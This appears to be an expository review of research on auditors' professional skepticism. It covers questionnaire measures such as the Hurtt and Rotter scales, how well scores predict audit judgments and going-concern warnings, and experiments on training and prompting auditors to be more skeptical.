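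They also concluded that the scale worked better in Arabic, but their figures give only mixed support for this. When they limited the analysis to six factors, self-confidence separated from suspension of judgment in the Arabic version but not in the English one. In the seven-factor analysis, however, 28 of the English items had a clear loading, compared with 21 of the Arabic ones. Alpha was also higher in English, at 0.93 against 0.90.

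In the United States, too, suspension of judgment was not clearly distinct from the other traits. Robinson set the analysis to find six factors and took the result as support for Hurtt's structure. But two of the five items on suspending judgment loaded only on the self-confidence factor, and a third loaded on curiosity and self-determination. With 65 students and 30 items, some of this could be chance, but the same problem appeared in Malaysia and Qatar. This is a difficulty for the neutral view of skepticism, because the part of the scale closest to that view measures whether people withhold a conclusion until the evidence is in.

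The self-determination items may correlate partly because of how Hurtt worded them. Five of the six are reversed, and they make up most of the reversed items on the whole scale. People often respond differently to negatively worded statements, whatever the subject.

Some researchers have changed the scale to suit their data. *The effect of hypothesis framing, prior expectation and professional trait scepticism* (Das, 2016), a master's thesis, tested it on auditors in the United States and students at an Australian university. The full scale fitted poorly, so Das tried 23 items and then settled on 16. Removing items until a model fits nearly always improves the fit in the same sample, so the short version needs testing on new people. *Exploring Hurtt’s Professional Scepticism Scale for Accounting Students* (Muhammad, Ghani and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a version with 22 modified items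 is suitable for university students. *An empirical evaluation of future auditors in the U.S.A. and India* (Dickey, Bell and Beldona, 2022) used all 30 items but divided them into three dimensions instead of six.

These disagreements matter less to a researcher who uses only the total score, as Hurtt intended, than to one who wants to compare countries or claim that a course improved a particular trait. A total of 130 may not mean the same thing in two countries if the items group together differently in each.

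### Measuring distrust

The Hurtt scale largely reflects the neutral view of skepticism. Researchers interested in presumptive doubt have used a much older questionnaire, the Interpersonal Trust Scale, which the psychologist Julian Rotter published in 1967. Its 25 items cover trust in parents, salespeople, judges, politicians, the news media and people in general. One item is "most salesmen are honest in describing their products". Respondents answer each item from 1 to 5, for a total between 25 and 125. Researchers then reverse the total so that low trust counts as high skepticism.

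Accounting researchers borrowed at least one trust questionnaire besides Rotter's scale. According to Quadackers, an earlier study of auditing students adapted a scale that measures how much people trust their life partners.

Quadackers gave Rotter's scale to 291 Dutch auditors. Before reversal, their scores averaged 73, close to the midpoint of 75, so as a group they were neither especially trusting nor distrustful. The scale's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.76. Senior auditors trusted people more than junior ones did, although partners, who own and run the firms, made the most skeptical judgments in the accompanying experiment. The survey compared different people at one point in time, so it does not show whether auditors become more trusting during their careers or whether trusting people are more likely to be promoted.

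Ninety-six auditors in the study completed both the Rotter and Hurtt scales, and their scores were not significantly correlated. Another 85 completed the Hurtt scale and a questionnaire on the need for closure, the desire for a definite answer instead of ambiguity. People who readily suspend judgment should have little need for closure, but Quadackers found no significant correlation between these scores either. Only five of Hurtt's items concern suspending judgment, which may explain part of this result. Even so, an auditor who scores as highly skeptical on one questionnaire may score near the average on another.

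The choice of scale can affect a study's conclusions. Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, tested whether neutrality or presumptive doubt better describes auditors' judgments. The International Federation of Accountants' *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III* reports that the measure of presumptive doubt predicted those judgments better. This finding does not show which attitude makes auditors more accurate.

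A reversed trust score is also an imperfect measure of presumptive doubt. An auditor might distrust politicians and salespeople but assess a client's invoices neutrally. Another might think well of most people and still insist on outside confirmation of every large sale because the job requires it.

### Measuring skepticism in one task

Neither questionnaire can show how skeptical an auditor was at a particular time. In a dissertation, Robinson therefore rewrote part of the Hurtt scale to measure this state skepticism, and Robinson, Curtis and Robertson published a state scale in 2018. The dissertation version has 12 items, which students answered from 1 to 7 after working through an audit case. For example, "I take my time when making decisions" became "While working on this case, I took my time when making decisions". Another item covered whether the student had questioned statements by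 Phil, the company's controller.

To decide which traits to include, Robinson gave the full Hurtt scale to auditing students twice within three months, before and after they studied professional skepticism. Scores rose, mostly on the questioning mind, suspension of judgment and search for knowledge. Robinson took this as a sign that these three traits vary with circumstances, and left out the other three. However, there was no comparison group, and some students may have given the answers that the course had taught them an auditor should give.

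Robinson also added two items on searching for information. Hurtt's items on this trait mostly concern enjoying the search, but people may also search hard because the situation requires it. For example, an auditor can find a box of delivery notes tedious and still go through it carefully.

The 12 items had an alpha of 0.87. Among the 65 students, the correlation between trait and state scores was 0.17, which was not statistically significant. Robinson concluded that the two scales measure different things. They probably do to some extent, but the sample was too small to show that they are unrelated. The result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4. The trait scores did correlate significantly, at 0.35, with the three items on questioning.

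The state scale matches people's behavior more closely, partly because people use it to report what they have just done. In the experiment, students could open up to three envelopes of extra evidence. The number they opened correlated at 0.82 with their scores on the items about searching for information. But one of those items was whether they had used all the resources available, so someone who had just opened all three envelopes would be expected to agree. The scale is therefore a reasonable check on whether people noticed their own behavior, but weak evidence that a skeptical state of mind caused it.

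### Objections to the questionnaires

Hurtt's items describe life in general and don't mention invoices, clients or deadlines, so the answers may be poor predictors of how someone behaves in a particular audit. Khan and Oczkowski, in *The link between trait and state professional skepticism*, combined results from earlier experiments and found no noticeable relationship, on average, between trait scores and the skepticism people showed in a task. Nolder and Kadous propose measuring auditors' attitudes toward the specific risk in front of them instead.

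Respondents are also judging themselves, and auditors can easily tell which answers make them look good. An applicant for an audit job has an obvious reason to agree with "I often reject statements unless I have proof that they are true". Anonymous research removes much of that incentive, but people can still be wrong about themselves. The item "I usually notice inconsistencies in explanations" is particularly hard to answer accurately, because people don't know about the inconsistencies they missed.

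Scores may also reflect other parts of personality. In *Understanding Professional Skepticism Through an Ethics Lens*, Shaub studied 119 first-year auditors and found that Hurtt scores tended to be higher among those with stronger ethical reasoning, more concern for others and more egocentrism. Concern for others and egocentrism are an odd combination, which could mean that skeptical people differ from others in several ways, or that some respondents tend to choose high numbers on any questionnaire.

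A more basic limitation is that none of the items has a right answer. Two auditors could both score 150 even if one can tell forged invoices from real ones and the other is equally suspicious of both. In signal detection terms, the scale measures neither discrimination nor the threshold at which a person objects. It also has no item on whether people drop a suspicion when good evidence shows it was mistaken.

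Research outside auditing shows that people can be more skeptical without being better at reasoning. In *Relations between Scientific Skepticism, Scientific Reasoning Skill, Psychological Knowledge, and Dispositions*, Brode, Bensley and colleagues (2023) used a different questionnaire that measures scientific skepticism. People with higher scores were less cynical and dogmatic, and less likely to accept common misconceptions about clinical psychology, but they did no better on a test of scientific reasoning. This was a small conference presentation about another kind of skepticism, so it provides little direct evidence about auditors.

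Defenders of the Hurtt scale can reply that it was never supposed to measure performance. In Hurtt's theory, a person's traits and present circumstances together produce a skeptical mindset, which then influences behavior. On this view, the scale can correctly describe an auditor as curious and independent-minded even if that auditor misses a fraud because of inexperience.

This is a reasonable defense of the scale as a measure of disposition, provided the disposition affects conduct in some circumstances. It helps less if a firm wants to use the scores. Quadackers suggests that firms might give staff personality tests, consider skeptical traits when hiring, or balance more and less skeptical people within a team. A firm doing any of these would need evidence that people with higher scores are better at telling sound accounts from misstated ones.

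## Whether questionnaire scores predict what auditors do

A firm that hired people for their high Hurtt scores would be assuming that high scorers behave more skeptically at work. Some researchers have tested this by giving auditors a questionnaire and an invented case, then checking whether high scorers treat the case with more suspicion. Others have compared partners' scores with the opinions those partners signed in real audits. Both kinds of study have found weak relationships between scores and behavior, and most measured how much auditors doubted but not whether the doubt was correct.

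### The average correlation

Khan and Oczkowski found 32 studies that compared trait skepticism with state skepticism. Fifteen reported simple correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Dropping one extreme result left 72 correlations from 14 studies, of which 55 were positive and 17 negative. They averaged 0.14, or 0.11 with more weight on the more precise estimates.

Suppose an audit firm gives the Hurtt scale to 200 applicants and hires the 100 with the highest scores. If scores have a correlation of 0.14 with skeptical behavior, 54 or 55 of those hired will probably show more skepticism in a given task than the typical applicant, compared with 50 if the firm hired at random.

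Even 0.14 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results. In a study of 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, while in a study of 400 people 0.10 is enough. If researchers leave their insignificant results unpublished, the small studies that do appear will tend to report large correlations. Khan and Oczkowski looked for this pattern by fitting a line through the 72 results:

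expected correlation = 0.03 + 1.14 × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise a result is. It is about 0.10 in a study of 100 people and 0.05 in a study of 400, so the line predicts a correlation of 0.14 in the smaller study and 0.09 in the larger one. A study so large that it had no sampling error would find a correlation of about 0.03, which is not significantly different from zero.

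This correction assumes that imprecise studies report higher correlations because of selective publication, but they may also differ in design. When Khan and Oczkowski accounted for features such as the use of students or the riskiness of the case, imprecise studies no longer reported significantly higher correlations. They acknowledged that the apparent bias could be due to study design, yet still concluded that publication bias explained the drop to 0.03. The fuller model's baseline of 0.025 is not a better average, because it applies only to controlled experiments that measured the actions of practicing auditors. The average correlation with behavior in a single task could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 0.15.

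These figures may also understate the importance of traits, because random error in either measure weakens a correlation. Correcting for error in the questionnaires raised the plain average only to 0.155, but Khan and Oczkowski lacked the information to correct for error in the measures of behavior. One judgment about one case is probably a poor guide to how someone usually behaves. If lasting differences between people accounted for only 40 percent of the variation in such judgments, the corrected correlation would be about 0.25.

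The average also combines very different studies. Khan and Oczkowski set out to review experiments but classify 10 of the 15 studies as surveys. The outcomes range from ethical judgments and fraud detection to auditors' incomes. One study, by Cohen and colleagues (2017), reported correlations about 0.16 lower than the others. No feature of study design made as large a difference. The study's outcomes included how much auditors felt partners supported skepticism and whether they planned to quit, neither of which measures skepticism in a task.

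Khan and Oczkowski report in their abstract that the correlation was lower in studies that used Rotter's trust scale and in low-risk cases, and higher among graduates than among experienced professionals. Only the effect of low risk, a reduction of about 0.07, was significant on their strictest test. If that result is right, a skeptical disposition matters less when nothing looks wrong, which would be a problem because auditing standards require skepticism then too.

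### Suspicion of a finance chief's explanation

In the best-known experiment comparing the neutral view with presumptive doubt, Quadackers and colleagues studied 96 auditors from a Dutch Big Four firm. In an earlier dissertation, Quadackers described the case and reported results for 376 auditors from all four firms, apparently including these 96.

The auditors were planning the audit of a fictional company whose gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, had risen unexpectedly. Its finance chief attributed the increase to a change in the mix of products sold. Half the auditors, chosen at random, read that the company had a weak control environment. Its managers preferred accounting methods that let them manage earnings, often argued with auditors and earned bonuses based on profit. The other half read about cautious managers who followed internal rules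 strictly and received mostly fixed salaries.

The auditors estimated the likelihood that the finance chief's explanation accounted for nearly all of the increase. They also listed other possible explanations, gave the likelihood of each, and budgeted hours for the audit, knowing that the previous year's audit had taken 100 hours. Later they estimated the likelihood of fraud and filled in the questionnaires.

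Distrust predicted the auditors' responses better than Hurtt scores did, particularly when controls were weak. The dissertation's figures for the larger sample show that auditors who scored 10 points lower on trust put the likelihood of fraud about 10 percentage points higher under weak controls and about 3 points higher under strong controls. Hurtt scores did not significantly predict estimates of fraud. They did predict how many errors auditors suggested as explanations, but when controls were strong, a 10-point higher score went with only about 0.3 more errors.

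The description of the company mattered more to auditors' fraud estimates than their scores on either questionnaire. For an auditor with average trust, reading about weak controls instead of strong ones raised the estimated likelihood of fraud by 23 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation difference in trust changed the estimate by 8 or 9 points when controls were weak and by less than 3 when they were strong.

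Some of the relationships may be due to chance. The dissertation tested four questionnaires against six outcomes, making 24 comparisons, not counting tests of whether controls changed the relationship. Three of the 24 were significant at the 5 percent level in the expected direction, when chance alone would produce about one. A fourth was in the opposite direction, with auditors who had a greater need for quick answers suggesting more possible errors under strong controls. The evidence for distrust is somewhat stronger than this count implies, because its effect also varied significantly with the strength of controls on four of the six outcomes.

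When controls were strong, less trusting auditors proposed fewer possible errors than their more trusting colleagues but considered each one more likely. This result is hard to interpret as simply more or less skepticism. Quadackers suggested that the less trusting auditors were favoring depth over breadth, but they might equally have settled too early on a few suspicions, which would be a failure to suspend judgment.

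The case had no correct answer, so there was no way to tell whether an auditor who put the likelihood of fraud at 50 percent was more accurate than one who put it at 20 percent. Quadackers and colleagues still concluded that their findings support presumptive doubt as the appropriate attitude, because auditing standards call for more skepticism when risk is higher. But auditors who react more strongly to signs of risk may be overreacting.

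The outcomes may also have favored the distrust scale. Someone who generally expects dishonesty will suspect a finance chief of it, while a neutral auditor might think of several innocent and several guilty explanations. Quadackers noted that the number of error explanations is closer to presumptive doubt and the total number of alternatives is closer to neutrality. But Hurtt scores did not significantly predict the total number of alternatives either, so the choice of outcomes does not fully explain the Hurtt scale's weak results.

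### The order of evidence

Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, used a task that comes closer to testing how well auditors reason. They studied recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest evidence. If two groups of auditors receive the same facts in different orders, they should on average reach the same conclusion. A gap between the groups is therefore a mistake, even if nobody knows the correct conclusion.

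The participants were 253 auditors at a Big Four firm in Germany, all with at least three years' experience. They estimated how likely a struggling steel company was to survive the next 12 months, using a case based on a real audit. Koch and colleagues avoided a fraud case because they thought signs of fraud might make everyone suspicious and hide differences in disposition.

In the first experiment, 161 auditors gave an initial estimate of survival and then read two encouraging and two discouraging pieces of evidence, revising their estimate after each. A randomly chosen half read the encouraging evidence last. In the second experiment, 92 auditors read eight longer pieces of evidence and gave a new estimate only at the end. The table shows how the average estimate changed, in percentage points. In the first experiment, Koch and colleagues also divided the auditors by their scores on the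 three Hurtt traits that concern evidence: a questioning mind, suspension of judgment and search for knowledge.

| Group | Good news last | Bad news last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all auditors | +8.4 | −4.0 | 12.4 |
| Lower scores on the evidence traits | +11.1 | −5.4 | 16.5 |
| Higher scores on the evidence traits | +5.0 | −2.6 | 7.6 |
| Second experiment, all auditors | +0.8 | −10.9 | 11.7 |

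The gap was less than half as large among auditors who scored higher on the evidence traits, but a difference this big could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.087). The total Hurtt score had no significant effect, and the other three traits made almost no difference. These results fit the idea that curiosity and patience help people weigh evidence while self-confidence does not, but they need confirming in a new sample. Experience in the steel industry also reduced the bias, with stronger statistical evidence (p = 0.030).

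In the second experiment, auditors with higher Hurtt scores reported more effort, and those who reported more effort seemed less affected by the order. The first relationship was strong, but the second was only marginally significant (p = 0.092). The auditors rated their own effort on two items, about thinking intensively and concentrating. People who describe themselves as curious and careful on one questionnaire may well describe themselves as hardworking on another.

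In the first experiment, auditors with higher Hurtt scores rated the evidence as no more or less relevant than other auditors did. In the second, auditors who scored 10 points higher put the company's chance of survival almost 4 percentage points higher in their final estimates, after controlling for effort and initial estimates. These results are consistent with the neutral view, and they mean a high Hurtt score need not lead to more objections.

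Earlier experiments gave mixed results, according to a summary by Koch and colleagues. Peytcheva (2014) found that trait skepticism improved students' performance on a reasoning task but did not help auditors. Carpenter and Reimers (2013) found that trait skepticism had no effect on auditors' estimates of fraud risk. Popova (2013) found no effect on initial estimates, though more skeptical participants were more critical of later evidence.

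A 2008 working paper by Hurtt, Eining and Plumlee is more informative about accuracy, because its audit files contained problems to find. According to Quadackers, auditors with higher Hurtt scores found more contradictions in the files but fewer mechanical errors. They may have focused on whether the explanations made sense and checked the arithmetic less carefully. Counting only contradictions would have made them look like better checkers overall.

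### Warnings about companies in trouble

In some countries, researchers can identify the partner who signed each audit opinion, so they can compare partners' questionnaire scores with their decisions on real audits. They often study going-concern warnings, in which an auditor reports serious doubt about a company's survival.

*Audit Partner Trait Skepticism and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions* (2026) combined questionnaire answers from 136 Belgian partners with their audit opinions on companies in financial distress. The sample covered 19,200 company-years (one company in one year) from 2008 to 2017, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. Auditors issued going-concern warnings in about 26 percent of cases. Highly skeptical partners were about 2.6 percentage points more likely to issue one, a rate of roughly 28 percent compared with 25 percent. The relationship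 was stronger among partners with experience in more industries, which the researchers treated as a sign of competence. It was also stronger among those with more clients, which they treated as a sign of independence, since a partner with many clients depends less on any one of them.

A 2016 conference abstract, *Does Professional Skepticism Affect Audit Quality?*, appears to describe an early version of this research. It also links partners' skepticism to more warnings at distressed Belgian companies, but only weakly at Big Four firms. The researchers suggested that large firms are better at keeping one trusting partner from affecting the final opinion, which would make sense if their reviewers catch what the partner accepts too easily.

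Data from Sweden show a similar pattern. In a 2018 working paper reviewed by Khan and Oczkowski, Knechel and colleagues gave the Hurtt scale to 702 lead auditors at Big Four firms and 1,196 at other firms. Auditors with higher scores issued more audit reports that were not clean, but only outside the Big Four.

The Belgian conference abstract also reports that clients of more skeptical auditors had lower discretionary accruals. These are the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' estimates instead of cash received or paid, and high levels can suggest that managers have made the results look better than they were. Companies may have reported more cautiously because a skeptical auditor challenged them, or cautious companies may have chosen skeptical auditors. More skeptical auditors also earned higher fees, which could reflect extra work or riskier clients.

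Other traits can produce more warnings too. Kerckhofs, in *Partner Narcissism in a Private Market Setting*, studied 795 Belgian partners over the same ten years, using signature size to measure narcissism, and found that more narcissistic partners also issued more warnings to distressed companies. Signature size is a crude measure of personality, but the result suggests that frequent warnings may not indicate skepticism. A self-important partner may be less afraid of upsetting a client without being better at weighing the evidence. The two findings may overlap, since Shaub found that more egocentric auditors tended to have higher Hurtt scores.

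### Whether the extra warnings are right

Researchers who study the accuracy of warnings usually count false warnings, which go to companies that survive for at least a year, and missed failures, which are companies that fail without a warning. An increase in warnings could come with almost any combination of these two errors.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 distressed companies will fail within a year. Less skeptical partners warn about 250 companies, including 35 of the 50. More skeptical partners warn about 276, an increase of 2.6 percentage points. If they warn more readily but are no better at telling which companies will fail, only one or two of the 26 extra warnings will go to companies that fail, and the rest will go to survivors. If they are better at telling which companies will fail, as many as 15 of the extra warnings could be correct. The rate of warnings is the same in both cases. The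 American Accounting Association's summary presents the higher rate as evidence of better auditing, but the figures it reports are consistent with either case.

A false warning in this sense isn't always a mistake. Auditors have to report serious uncertainty, so a company with a 30 percent chance of collapse may deserve a warning even though it will probably survive. The warning can also affect whether the company survives, for example by frightening a bank into calling in a loan or persuading the owners to put in more money. Error counts are more useful for comparing partners with similar clients than for judging individual warnings.

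Khurana and colleagues found that audit partners from more trusting cultures gave fewer false warnings than partners from less trusting ones, without missing significantly more failures. The reduction in false warnings appeared mainly where partners were normally more conservative, and it was smaller when managers were less trustworthy. This suggests that at least some partners were too skeptical, and that the more trusting ones adjusted their trust to the managers they dealt with.

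If misses really did not increase, the more trusting partners were better at telling safe companies from endangered ones. But a change in misses is hard to detect because failures are rare. If each group had 50 failures, for example, the difference between 15 and 18 misses would not be statistically significant. Trust also seems to have had a drawback, since partners from trusting cultures were associated with more earnings management within the accounting rules. A partner could be right to trust managers about whether a company will survive but trust them too much about its profits.

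*Is There a Dark Side to Societal Trust in Auditors' Going Concern Assessments?* (Ahn and Akamah, 2022) found a less favorable result for trust in society as a whole. Auditors in high-trust settings issued fewer warnings overall. They gave fewer false warnings but missed more failures, as one would expect if trust made them require stronger evidence before warning but didn't change how well they could tell which companies would fail. The two studies show that counting warnings is a poor substitute for measuring both kinds of error, but neither gave partners a skepticism questionnaire, so they do not show how accurate high scorers are.

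The *Exploratory study on addressing going concern in statutory audits* (2025), by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, found that auditors were increasingly reporting serious uncertainty at clients that later went bankrupt. The AFM said it wanted the trend to continue, but the trend would look the same if auditors had become readier to warn about any struggling company.

Even the misses can be hard to count. *Accountability under pressure* examined 572 Dutch bankruptcies from 2012 to 2020, all of organizations required to have an audit. Only a minority had filed an audit opinion in the year before bankruptcy. Researchers who count only the opinions on file would leave out many of the organizations closest to collapse.

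### What auditors say about their own work

An audit opinion follows months of work, most of which leaves no public record. To study that work, Hardies, Janssen and colleagues asked more than 600 auditors at six firms, from junior staff to partners, which skeptical actions they had taken in one of their own audits (*Using Field-Based Evidence to Understand the Antecedents to Auditors' Skeptical Actions*, 2025).

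Trait skepticism was among the five most important predictors of skeptical actions. The others were the firm's overall professional orientation, how accountable auditors felt, how motivated they were and whether they intended to behave skeptically. Their intentions depended most on social norms (what they thought other people expected of them) and less on their own attitudes toward skepticism and their confidence that they could exercise it. Industry expertise and audit knowledge were also predictors of skeptical actions.

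This finding supports trait questionnaires more than the experiments did, but the same people described both their personalities and their conduct. Some of the relationship may therefore arise because people who see themselves as skeptical describe both that way. A similar objection applies to the results on norms and accountability, though it is less obvious why seeing oneself as skeptical would lead someone to report more pressure from colleagues.

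What others expect may help explain why doubt does not always lead to action. In *How do Auditors Move from Skeptical Judgment to Skeptical Action?* (2019), eight experienced auditors described their work in repeated interviews. Whether they acted on their doubts depended partly on whether they expected acting to achieve anything. Eight people are too few to show how common this is.

### Why experiments and audit records can disagree

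Sample size partly explains why the experiments and the Belgian data seem to conflict. If highly skeptical partners handled about half the companies, a gap of 2.6 percentage points around an average of 26 percent corresponds to a correlation of only 0.03, which happens to match Khan and Oczkowski's corrected average. An experiment would need nearly 9,000 auditors to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small, and the German experiments had 161 and 92.

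The Belgian study covered far more decisions, but all 19,200 came from only 136 partners, so the sample is less impressive than it first appears. Each partner contributed an average of 141 company-years, so a difference of 2.6 percentage points would add up to about four extra warnings per partner over the decade. A disposition can therefore make a visible difference over a career even if it is nearly useless for predicting a single decision.

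Experiments have an advantage because every participant sees the same case. In practice, firms may give their riskiest clients to skeptical partners, and companies that expect trouble may avoid those partners. Researchers can adjust for each company's financial condition, but a partner may know things about a client that aren't in the accounts. Part of the 2.6-point difference could therefore come from differences between clients.

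The type of firm may also matter. The Dutch and German experiments used Big Four auditors, while the Belgian and Swedish relationships were stronger outside the Big Four. A Big Four auditor's disposition could affect early judgments that the firm's reviewers later correct, in which case the effect would appear in an experiment but not in the final opinion.

Experiments usually measure judgments, while a going-concern warning is an action that can anger a client. Khan and Oczkowski found correlations about 0.13 higher for actions than for judgments, though the difference was not significant on their strictest test. Hurtt's scale includes self-confidence and independence, which could matter more when an auditor gives a client bad news than when the auditor gives an anonymous estimate. Partners with higher scores might therefore be more willing to report the danger they see, even if they see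 no more of it than other partners. This might explain why higher scorers were more optimistic about a company's survival in the German experiment but issued more warnings in Belgium.

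## Experiments on training auditors to be more skeptical

An audit firm that cannot reliably select skeptical people with a questionnaire may try to train its existing staff. There is little evidence on whether this works. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) summarized a review of skepticism research that went to the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) in December 2015, and noted that few studies had considered training. Existing experiments have tested interventions ranging from a single instruction to a whole university course.

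### What firms teach

Gissel (2018), in *Professional Skepticism*, asked American accountants how their firms teach skepticism. Audit partners and managers at 32 firms answered, 24 of them at local firms and only one at a Big Four firm. Twenty-five of the firms gave some training in skepticism, most of them once a year. Of those 25, 22 had senior staff mentor junior staff, 14 used lectures, and only 4 used case studies and 3 role-playing. Firms that train their staff may have been more likely to answer, so the share of all firms that teach skepticism could be lower.

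What junior auditors learn from mentoring depends on the mentor and the client they are assigned. Gissel's respondents suggested that mentors mostly stress the importance of skepticism and comment on performance, without teaching people how to be skeptical. Mentors may not agree on what they are teaching, since 46 of 66 auditors thought the meaning of professional skepticism was subjective. One respondent described a partner, an auditor with considerable training in risk assessment, who "thinks everyone is cheating on their income tax returns". Junior staff might learn that partner's low threshold for suspicion along with any skill in reading evidence.

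### Telling auditors their scores

Some international audit firms give junior auditors the Hurtt questionnaire, tell them their scores and urge the low scorers to be more skeptical. In *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested the scores and the urging, separately and together. Participants filled in the questionnaire and a week later examined two simulated confirmation exceptions, in which a customer's reply disagrees with the client's books. For example, a hotel chain might say it owes a furniture wholesaler $1.6 million when the wholesaler has recorded $2 million. The cause could be a payment in transit or an invented sale.

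| What participants received | Skeptical actions | Accuracy of skeptical judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Their Hurtt score | Increased | No improvement |
| A prompt to be more skeptical | No change | Improved |
| The firms' practice, which combines the two | Increased | Improved |

Participants who learned their scores did more work but were no better at judging the exceptions, which is what a lower threshold would produce. The prompt's effect was closer to better discrimination. These interpretations are approximate, because Saiewitz and colleagues measured actions and judgments separately, and two exceptions per person are too few to estimate individual hit and false alarm rates.

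Judging exceptions more accurately can help auditors direct their effort better without changing the total, which may explain why the people who judged more accurately did not act differently overall. For example, an auditor who spends four hours on two exceptions might move an hour from a harmless one to a worrying one. Researchers who measured only total hours would miss this improvement and rate the score report as the better intervention.

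Telling people their scores may have misled them. The scores did not predict skeptical behavior in this experiment, so an auditor told they were not skeptical enough may have been no more trusting than anyone else. The scores are also imprecise enough to put many average auditors on the wrong side of a cutoff. UNLV, the university where Saiewitz works, says of the version accepted by the journal *Accounting Horizons* that the practice may benefit people with low trait skepticism but may have unintended consequences for those with high trait skepticism. On this evidence, a firm that wants better judgments without extra work should keep the prompt and drop the score report.

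The experiment is weaker evidence about how long a prompt's effect lasts. A week separated the questionnaire from the audit task, but the prompt may have come closer to the task. If participants read it just before they looked at the exceptions, it affected their state for one sitting.

### Prompts for beginners and experts

*Professional skepticism and auditor cognitive performance in a hypothesis-testing task* (Peytcheva, 2014) tested a prompt on 78 auditing students and 85 practicing auditors, using a reasoning problem that has a right answer. They read an audit case and chose the evidence they needed to test a claim by management. The problem was a version of the Wason selection task, which psychologists have used since the 1960s to study how people test rules.

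Suppose the wholesaler's managers say that every sale in the ledger has a signed delivery note. The auditor has four folders and can see one fact about each: a recorded sale, an order that nobody recorded as a sale, a signed delivery note, and a missing delivery note. The auditor should open the folder with the recorded sale, to see whether it has a signed note, and the folder with the missing note, to see whether someone recorded a sale anyway. Many people open the folder with the signed note instead. That folder cannot disprove the claim, because a signed note is consistent with it whether or not the sale was recorded.

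In the standard version of the task, opening all four folders is also wrong, so an auditor who responds to a skepticism prompt by asking for everything does not score any better. This makes the task a fairly good test of such a prompt.

Half the participants received a prompt based on presumptive doubt. It improved the students' choices but not the auditors'. Someone who expects a claim to be false has a reason to look for evidence that would disprove it, so doubt can improve people's reasoning as well as make them quicker to object. The experienced auditors may already have thought this way, or may have had habits that a short prompt could not change. However, a statistically significant effect in students but not in auditors does not prove that the two groups respond differently.

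Peytcheva also tried a prompt that told people to watch for cheating. Some psychologists believe that people reason better when looking for someone who breaks a social agreement, but this prompt did not help either group. In a conference version of the paper, *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Cognitive Performance in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, Peytcheva broke the Hurtt scores down by trait. Higher self-confidence was associated with better choices among students and worse ones among auditors. If that result is reliable, a course that made experienced auditors more self-confident could raise their Hurtt scores while making them worse at testing claims.

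Another experiment found the reverse pattern, in which an instruction helped experienced auditors but not beginners. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned auditors statements that chief executives had made on conference calls with investors, some from companies that had committed fraud and some from companies that had not. They also told some auditors, chosen at random, that signs of cognitive dissonance in speech help to detect deception. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when what they say conflicts with what they believe.

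Auditors who did not receive the instruction judged the fraudulent companies less accurately than the honest ones, but instructed auditors showed no such gap. The instructed auditors also described the red flags at the fraudulent companies more extensively, which suggests that they had learned something about where to look. The absence of a gap would not show this by itself, because auditors who became more suspicious of every company could also have closed it, by gaining accuracy on fraudulent companies and losing it on honest ones.

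Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois that new auditors "tend to see fraud where it doesn't exist" and later learn not to raise false alarms. The researchers think experienced auditors carry this lesson too far and need encouragement to act on what they notice. In signal detection terms, these auditors could discriminate fairly well but set their threshold too high. Beginners who received the instruction did no better than chance, presumably because they had little ability for it to bring out.

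The two experiments are compatible if a prompt works by supplying whatever the person lacks. Students may not think to look for disproof, and a general reminder to doubt can help them solve a puzzle that needs no audit experience. Experienced auditors may need permission to be suspicious and a specific sign to look for. This explanation is speculative, since the experiments differed in task as well as in prompt.

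Other prompts help people organize their doubts. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a thesis, describes an experiment in which auditors had to link red flags and unusual figures to what the client's managers were trying to achieve. If the wholesaler's managers earn bonuses on annual revenue, for instance, the auditor would consider how they might move January sales into December. Auditors given this prompt identified more of the relevant fraud risks, meaning the ways managers were most likely to be committing fraud. Counting relevant risks is better than counting every suspicion, because an auditor cannot score well just by making a long list.

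According to IFAC, Bauer found in 2015 that auditors became more skeptical when they were prompted to think about their profession's norms and values. The prompt contains no information about the client or the evidence, so any improvement in accuracy would have to come from auditors taking more care.

### Skeptical wording and nudges

A firm could also build the prompt into its ordinary documents, so that auditors see it on every job. Nolder and Kadous had suggested testing whether words such as "alert" would work better than the usual "review". Nolder, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis (2022) tested this in *Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve performance on an accounting estimate task*, with 58 experienced auditors from three Big Four firms. The auditors studied an important accounting estimate at a fictional German electronics manufacturer and answered questions about their initial views.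 They then read guidance from the audit firm on how to examine the estimate. For half of them, the guidance used words such as "open", "alert" and "unbiased". For the others, it used the auditing standard's own verbs, such as "test", "review" and "determine". Both groups then answered the same questions again.

Auditors who read the skeptical wording thought of more valid arguments about the estimate, including both those that supported management and those that challenged it. Counting both kinds fits the neutral view of skepticism and makes the increase a better sign than a rise in suspicion alone. These auditors also stayed concerned about a misstatement, while those who read the conventional wording became less concerned.

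The two groups still recommended about the same amount of further testing, even though concern was the strongest predictor of how much testing an auditor recommended. With about 29 auditors in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so a smaller effect on testing remains possible. In both groups, reading the guidance made auditors' testing plans more consistent with their beliefs about whether the estimate was reasonable. Having guidance may therefore affect an auditor's plans more than the adjectives in it do.

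Nolder and colleagues describe the skeptical group's judgments of the estimate as better, partly because its members agreed more with each other, but people can agree on a wrong answer. Every auditor saw the same company and estimate, so the experiment could not show whether the skeptical wording would also have made auditors more doubtful about a good estimate.

*Duality in skepticism*, by Blum and Hatfield (2025), offers a framework in which skeptical judgment and skeptical action differ in kind. The experiments on wording and Hurtt scores both fit this framework, since each changed either judgment or action but not both.

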